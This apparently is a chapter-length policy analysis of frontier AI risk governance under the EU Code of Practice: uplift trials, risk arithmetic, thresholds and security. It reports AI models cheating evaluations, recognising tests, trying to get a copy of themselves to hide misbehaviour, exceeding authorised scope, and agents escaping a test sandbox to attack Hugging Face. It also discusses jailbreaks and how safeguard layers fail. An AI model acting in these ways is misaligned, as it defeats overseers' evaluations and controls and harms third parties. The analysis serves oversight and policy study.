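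Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

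The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed all three. This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4 per cent with the models and 18.8 per cent without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

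Partial progress was more informative. The group with the models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. Because so few people had finished, the researchers decided after the trial to combine the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that people with the AI models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models may therefore have made no difference or even slightly reduced people's chances of success, but they are unlikely to have multiplied them by more than about 2.6. The analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight.

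The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice would order the wrong material and lose days. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. For example, four in ten never uploaded an image. However, those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

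The trial measured performance on laboratory tasks with models from mid-2025, not attacks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker could have more training, more time and a much better model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. One of their two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funding is a minor concern for the main result because the researchers registered the trial in advance and followed an analysis plan they fixed before learning who was in which group.

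*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes broader criteria for such studies. Researchers would have to look for uplift at several stages of an attack, which could include acquiring materials, making the weapon, delivering it and avoiding detection. The trial covered only part of one of these stages. Broader studies would cost more and, like this trial, would be limited because a hard task produces very few successes to count.

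### Cheating and recognising a test

Testing a model without human participants is cheaper and gives more data, but the results can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, intended to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

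The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
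|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a test of whether a model can do the assigned work. But a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

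METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable but depends more on this other evidence than on METR's own test.

METR also found that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. The test would then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour after release, which the Code calls a lack of external validity.

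OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected such open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

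This makes a good result hard to interpret, because a safe model and a model that hides its faults could both pass. Developers can look for evidence that is harder to fake by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, and by reading its written reasoning, provided they have not trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. METR considers it impossible to distinguish the two with a traditional evaluation before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

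### From a test result to an estimate

Test results are only one input to a risk estimate. Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the company must also model how the risk could lead to harm and estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of probability and impact, or a range of percentages and euros.

In its simplest form, the calculation for deliberate misuse is:

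$$\text{added harm per year} = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $p_1$ is the success rate with the model, $p_0$ is the success rate without it, and $H$ is the harm from each success.

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and 1 per cent of them succeed without AI. Both figures are invented. If the ratio of 1.42 from the laboratory trial applied to whole attacks, the success rate with the model would be 1.42 per cent:

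$$20 \times (0.0142 - 0.01) \approx 0.08$$

The model would then add about 0.08 successful attacks a year, or one every 12 years. Using the ends of the trial's interval gives a range of −0.05 to 0.32 attacks a year, so the data are compatible with both a small reduction in attacks and about one extra attack every three years. If each successful attack caused €1 billion of damage, another invented figure, the central estimate of added damage would be about €84 million a year.

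This wide range covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. With a baseline success rate of 5 per cent, the central estimate would rise from 0.08 to 0.42. The formula also assumes that the model does not affect how many people try. If the model encouraged ten more attempts a year, for a total of 30, it would add about 0.23 successes, nearly three times the original estimate. A company that measures only how much a model helps each attacker would miss this effect.

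The estimated risk also depends on whether the ratio applies to the whole attack or to each step. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps and the model makes each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed. The chance of completing all five then rises by a factor of about 5.8, and the model adds almost one successful attack a year. The trial provides some evidence against this compounding, because the researchers' statistical analysis gave a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks. But that estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

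### Quantitative models of cyberattacks

Researchers have built much more detailed versions of this calculation for cyberattacks, where there are more past cases to learn from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

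They divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then gaining wider access to it, and treated every step as necessary. The chance of success is then:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the AI model's score on a hacking benchmark. Small differences between experts' estimates can have large effects when the probabilities for each step are multiplied together. For a five-step attack, an expert who gives each step an 80 per cent chance of success gets an overall chance of 33 per cent, while an expert who gives each step 90 per cent gets 59 per cent.

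To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The nine considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from the ranges each expert considered plausible and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible annual losses.

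For the full set of scenarios, they used language models to simulate experts with different backgrounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes several checks on these simulated experts, including whether their estimates of AI's effect rise with the difficulty of the benchmark. In the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Partly as a result, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

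In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced them in the other two. The simulated experts gave a plausible reason for the reductions, which is that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But their estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of enormous losses. Some of the apparent fall in risk therefore probably comes from the method.

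The scenarios also leave out improvements in defence, such as companies using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues still think that developers should work towards numerical estimates. Most safety frameworks require stronger safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold, but a company that never estimates the level of risk cannot tell how much those safeguards reduce it. Numerical estimates also show exactly where experts disagree. Murray and colleagues point out that the nuclear power and aviation industries moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment for similar reasons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a gradual path from identifying the worst case to producing families of curves that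 show the likelihood of different levels of harm and the confidence in each estimate.

The objection is that such figures look far more precise than the evidence allows. Nuclear engineers can consult records of how often a type of valve has failed, but nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks that used advanced AI, and even cybercriminals rarely publish their failures. In the expert study, one participant estimated a value for attacks with AI at a third of the baseline figure, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Such an error is hard to spot once a simulation has combined it with other people's estimates. An executive who reads that a model will cause 0.08 extra attacks a year may also forget the uncertainty interval around that number.

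These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but a verbal rating has similar weaknesses. Two experts may both call a risk "moderate" when one means a 2 per cent chance and the other means 30 per cent, and they may never discover that they disagree unless they give numerical ranges. Numerical estimates can also help a company decide what to find out next. In the worked example, plausible changes to the baseline and the number of attempts moved the central estimate about as much as moving across the trial's whole interval did. Better information about attackers could therefore be as useful as another expensive trial.

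For now, the Code lets companies express risk estimates in words or numbers, but it requires their estimation methods to be at least state of the art. If quantitative models improve and independent experts accept them, a company that still relies on labels such as "moderate" and "critical" may find it hard to show that it meets that standard.

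## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

After estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, a company still has to decide whether to release the model. Commitment 4 of the Code covers that decision. The company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so the decision depends heavily on what that limit is and who applies it.

### Tiers and other criteria

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, Measure 4.1 requires companies to define their measurable risk tiers by what a model can do. Companies may also include what the model tends to do or an estimate of the risk. They must explain how they use the tiers to reach a decision and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

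When a model reaches a tier, the company has to judge the safeguards as well as the test score to decide whether the model is too risky to release. For example, if a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, the risk may be acceptable when only 50 vetted security teams have access to it, but unacceptable when anyone can download it.

The company must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and a model can pass every individual check and still fail this one. Suppose a company tolerates a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster from each of the Code's four named risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

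$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039$$

Justifying a 1 per cent risk in each of four categories doesn't justify the combined risk, which is about 3.9 per cent if the four risks are independent. Published policies mostly set thresholds one category at a time, although Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall level of risk.

### How a safety margin changes a decision

When a company applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or the safeguards work less well than they did in testing.

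Suppose a company places a model in its second cyber tier if it can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 112 of 200 tasks, or 56 per cent. Without a margin, it is below the tier and the company can release it with its existing safeguards.

But 200 tasks is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 63 per cent. Suppose also that the company's last few models scored an average of 4 points higher after outsiders had worked with them for some months, and that the company expects better tools to add another 3 points before the next assessment. Allowing for these two gains alone gives a margin of 7 points, so the company should treat any score above 53 per cent as reaching the tier. The model's score is above that, so it now needs the stronger safeguards. Allowing another 7 points for sampling error would lower the threshold to 46 per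 cent, which is probably too cautious, since all three allowances are unlikely to be needed in full at once.

Any margin of more than 4 points changes the decision in this example. A company that chose 3 points would still release the model, and the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". The company must give the AI Office the details of its margin and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for proceeding would no longer hold. In this example, one such condition would be a new tool that raised the score by 5 points.

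### When the risk is not acceptable

Measure 4.2 applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the company must fix the problem before proceeding. If necessary, it can hold the model back, restrict who may use it, withdraw it or recall it before adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

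Some of these remedies don't work for every model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes. If it has published the model's parameters, it can remove the download page but can't recover copies that people have already downloaded. A safety margin that is adequate for a hosted model could therefore be far too thin for a downloadable one.

### How companies decide in practice

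Companies generally define their tiers by capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model in cybersecurity as one that can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

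The first version of OpenAI's framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that they may have had little practical function but argues that they helped people compare different models' capabilities. With only two tiers, a model can become much more dangerous without changing category.

Tests often fail to show whether a model has reached a risk threshold, so developers have to decide how to treat it by default. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated models as if they had reached a risk tier because they could not rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 before establishing whether the model needed it. OpenAI later began to plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High tier in cybersecurity.

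This kind of precautionary classification acts as a safety margin. Stronger filters block some legitimate users' harmless work, but underestimating the risk could leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The weakness of this approach is that whether a company "cannot rule out" a risk depends on how hard it tried to do so and when it stopped. Martino Lena counts the decision to stop testing among the choices that shape a safety claim but that providers need not disclose as decisions. A company that kept testing until it got a reassuring result might publish a report that looks the same as one from a company that stopped at a point fixed in advance.

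After the tests, a named body judges whether the risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an additional safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the document doesn't guarantee that either body sees every decision.

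### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it confirmed the classification, the first time it had placed any model at that level.

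According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full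 control.

The results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few hard targets to a wider class, and it chose the more cautious classification. That was a reasonable way to apply the rule, though another company could have read the same wording and classified the model as High.

Safeguards for a Critical model must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk during development as well as before release. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, stressed that OpenAI released Astra despite its own warning. The framework allows this because release depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI judged sufficient. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit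 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Whether the safeguards really were sufficient is harder to say. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once:

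$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and it leaves out OpenAI's classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and monitoring. It shows only that refusals alone could not have justified the release. OpenAI's case depends on how well all the layers work together, and the framework gives no figure for how well they must do so.

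OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems without being told to. It gave the model very hard tasks in a simulated environment that contained tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence of an improvement, but a model could also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses that possibility in a separate section.

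Critics had raised the problem of vague standards more than a year earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version, called it clearly better than the old one but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify a level of assurance for the safeguards. Astra's release supports this criticism, because the written rule would have justified waiting another three months just as well as it justified the release.

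The requirement for safeguards during development is also hard to meet. OpenAI learned from tests that Astra might have reached the Critical tier, so the model may already have had the capability while running under weaker controls. A company can reliably meet this kind of rule only by applying the safeguards before the model reaches the tier, so it again needs a margin.

Astra's classification also creates a problem under the Code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's published framework, so for cyber offence OpenAI needs to add a tier, or divide the existing ones more finely, in the framework it gives the AI Office. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The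 rewrite was necessary, but it meant that OpenAI was revising its strictest rules in the same weeks that it first had to apply them.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, depended on which of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons the model had reached. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones, which could do far more damage. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

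The first half of the finding requires misuse protections like those Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Because of the second half, the measures Anthropic reserves for CB-2 did not apply. Once Anthropic had classified the model, its release with CB-1 safeguards followed from the policy. In the Code's terms, CB-2 could also serve as the tier the model has not yet reached.

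Classifying the model is the difficult step, because nobody can safely test whether it helps someone design and use a new biological weapon. Evaluators rely instead on substitutes, such as expert opinion and harmless research tasks of similar difficulty. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore less certain than a finding that it cannot solve a given set of problems.

Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 threshold in May, four months before the release. The change may well have made the definition clearer. But when a company changes a threshold shortly before placing a model below it, readers need to know whether the model would have been below the old threshold too. The company could make this easier to judge by publishing its assessment under both definitions for the first model it releases after a change.

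### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November statement, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

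The written rule supports this decision. GPT-6.1 Astra is presumably at least as good at hacking as the original, so it would need the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had named unauthorised actions by the model as one of the two dangers those safeguards must cover, and a model that strays outside its instructions weakens one of the safeguards. OpenAI could perhaps have relied on stricter monitoring instead, but it has said that monitoring does not replace a well-aligned model.

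However, the framework does not specify how often a model may exceed its scope before the company must hold it back. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in one test in a thousand, OpenAI might have released it without breaking any written rule. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Another incident would have badly hurt its business, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to wait. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a flagship model, but it is weaker evidence that the framework stopped the release.

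Holding back the release also does not settle how OpenAI's own staff may use the model. An agent that ignores its limits can cause damage inside a company too. Under Measure 4.2, the company must also judge the risk from internal use acceptable. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the AI Act doesn't cover a model they never release.

### Marginal-risk clauses

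All the criteria so far concern the developer's own model. A marginal-risk clause lets the developer relax them because of what its competitors have already released.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta built the idea into its main test, which is whether a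 model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk. If a criminal can already download an equally capable, unprotected model, strict filters on a second model may do little except drive legitimate customers to the less careful company. The argument is strongest when the unprotected model is downloadable, because its release can't be undone. The Code accepts a version of this argument for security, since a signatory does not have to protect a model against theft under Commitment 6 if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

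The argument is weaker when several companies use it at once. Suppose 1 per cent of attempted attacks succeed without AI, 3 per cent succeed with the unprotected models that three companies already offer, and 3.2 per cent would succeed if a fourth company released one too. The fourth company would add only 0.2 percentage points, and each of the other three could similarly show that its own model adds little. Together, the four models would more than triple the success rate.

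The clauses also require a company to judge its competitors' safeguards from outside, when it would benefit from finding them weak. And a competitor's lapse may be temporary. If the competitor repairs its filters a month later, the company that lowered its own standards in response may then have the weakest safeguards in the market, and others can cite it to justify lowering theirs.

Commitment 4 contains no exception for competition. The company must show that the risks from its own model are acceptable, and the existence of a riskier model elsewhere is not evidence of that. The Code's lighter process for similar models allows comparison with a reference model, but the reference model must itself have acceptable risks. A marginal-risk clause, by contrast, compares the new model with one that the company considers unsafe.

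According to two CADE accounts, including *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office took the position at the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026 that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German trade publication Digital Magazin also reports that a company would have to document which competing model it was relying on and which checks it would still carry out, and that the Office had not yet settled on a method for judging such claims. These details may reflect the publication's interpretation, since CADE's accounts don't mention them.

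Even the cautious version does not define "exceptional". In a competitive market, it is fairly common for a rival to have a similar model with weaker safeguards. If that alone counts as exceptional, companies will be able to use the clauses most of the time. The Office could require the extra risk to be small even compared with a market in which no company had relaxed its safeguards, which would stop companies from citing one another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing their own.

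### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its whole policy in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. It also thought some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, would be very hard to achieve without help from governments and the rest of the industry. A company that leaves a promise in place while expecting to break it is not being honest with the public, so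 there is a case for replacing the promise with goals the company thinks it can meet.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and that Anthropic gave up its promise as that moment approached. Every leading developer can claim to be more careful than the others, so all of them could use the argument about careless rivals to justify continuing. The old promise also gave other companies and governments a public example to follow. Anthropic later added that it remained free to pause when its policy did not require it, but a company always has that freedom, so the statement adds no commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

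The strength of Anthropic's case depends on whether its rivals would continue if it paused, and on how much safety work requires access to the most advanced models. Both are hard to establish, and Anthropic has an interest in the answers. It could have promised to pause if specified competitors did the same, which would have answered the objection about acting alone while keeping a firm commitment.

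As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic has also promised to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable, whether or not a competitor is ahead. It still decides what "acceptable" means and can withdraw its signature, but while it remains a signatory it must justify that decision to the AI Office.

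## Safeguards and security

A company that releases a model because its safeguards make the risk acceptable, as OpenAI did with Astra, needs those safeguards to work. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety mitigations, which limit what a model does and what people can do with it. Commitment 6 covers security, mainly preventing outsiders, employees or the model itself from stealing or leaking the model's parameters. Both commitments apply throughout a model's life, including the months before release, when several serious failures occurred in 2026.

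### Safeguards in and around the model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes withstanding deliberate attack. An attacker may use a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the safeguards) or train the model further until it stops refusing. The safeguards must also suit the way the company distributes the model. A filter on the company's servers protects a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without it.

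The Code gives eight kinds of safeguard as examples, from cleaning the training data to offering tools that help other companies reduce the risk, but it doesn't make any of them compulsory. Developers of hosted models usually combine several layers:

- refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests;
- filters, often small AI models called classifiers, which check what goes into the main model and what comes out;
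- staged or vetted access, which gives the riskiest abilities only to users the company has checked, or releases them gradually;
- account monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across everything a user does.

Layered safeguards help because they fail in different ways. If someone split a dangerous project into 30 questions that each look harmless, the model might answer them all without triggering a filter, but account monitoring might still detect the pattern.

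Layered safeguards can share a weakness. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, about 85 in every 1,000 attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks would get past the refusals. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests. If it fails independently of the refusals, about 9 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If half of the 85 use a disguise that also fools the filter, about 47 succeed. A company therefore has to attack all its layers at once to find out how well they work together. Under the Code, the more a company's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be.

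Filters also block harmless work. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of dangerous requests but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 99 dangerous ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Vetted access reduces this problem because the company can loosen its filters for security researchers or biologists whose identity it has checked. Under the Code, methods that target a specific danger without blocking useful work also count as an advance in the state of the art.

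The refusal rate for Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's published figures on monitoring cover its speed and computing cost, but not the share of harmful actions it catches. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and the monitoring system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

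OpenAI also claimed in a technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged its models' attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the safeguards' designers had not seen.

### The attackers a company must withstand

Under Commitment 6, a company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences must stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects.

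The Code requires a company to withstand outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure from earlier operations but no existing access to the company. This describes a well-organised criminal group. Hostile states come under "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a state to target its model must plan for that. The Code does not specify how strong the state would be.

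Insiders include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and spies who have joined the company. They also include AI models with access to sensitive resources.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not require protection against sophisticated insiders at its third safety level, and that category seems to include some of the Code's examples. A company that aimed only for that published standard would struggle to satisfy Commitment 6, although the framework Anthropic gives the AI Office may go further. Anthropic also admits that it would struggle to keep out the most capable hostile states on its own.

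Appendix 4 lists the defences that follow from the goal:

| Area | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the company's networks | Multi-factor authentication, email filters, regular software updates |
| Unreleased parameters | Account for every copy and protect it in storage, transport and use | A register of all copies, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
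| Interfaces to the parameters | Limit which people and programs can reach them | Access checks at least every six months, code reviews, limits on output speed |
| Insiders | Stop theft or sabotage by staff and models | Background checks, sandboxes, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Find out whether the defences work | Attack exercises, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |

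A company can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same aim, and can phase in defences as a model becomes more capable. The security duty ends when the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them.

Some of these defences are simple but effective, such as limiting how fast data can be copied. If a model's parameters take up a trillion bytes, a thief who could copy a billion bytes a second would have them in about 17 minutes. At a million bytes a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team much more time to notice.

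Most of the appendix concerns theft of the model's parameters. It includes sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments for running a model or its code, as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. The 2026 incidents raised a different problem, because models in test environments reached other organisations' systems and sometimes attacked them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on finding and exploiting software flaws escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents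 were looking for solutions to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. Most had already obtained the answer by cheating but continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check their method.

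OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the company noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not appreciate the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
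| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | The next day, OpenAI connected it to the attack on Hugging Face |

The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role. OpenAI's monitoring had raised useful alerts before the attack but did not detect the attack itself in time. The clearest organisational failure was the response to the early alerts. In June, responders knew the agents were using an internal service to communicate but let them continue. In July, the people leading the response treated the problem mainly as an ordinary security breach, repaired the service and restarted the tests.

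Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their independent investigation therefore excluded the May observation and the June decision not to stop the test, so the public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of its most important organisational mistakes.

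### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored more limited access and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also strengthened the isolation of test environments, reduced standing access rights and monitored more of the models' activity. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule might well have changed the decision on 27 June.

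In August, OpenAI also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. The company was responding to both the Hugging Face attack and evidence of Astra's cyber abilities, so the pauses don't show how it would have responded to the attack alone.

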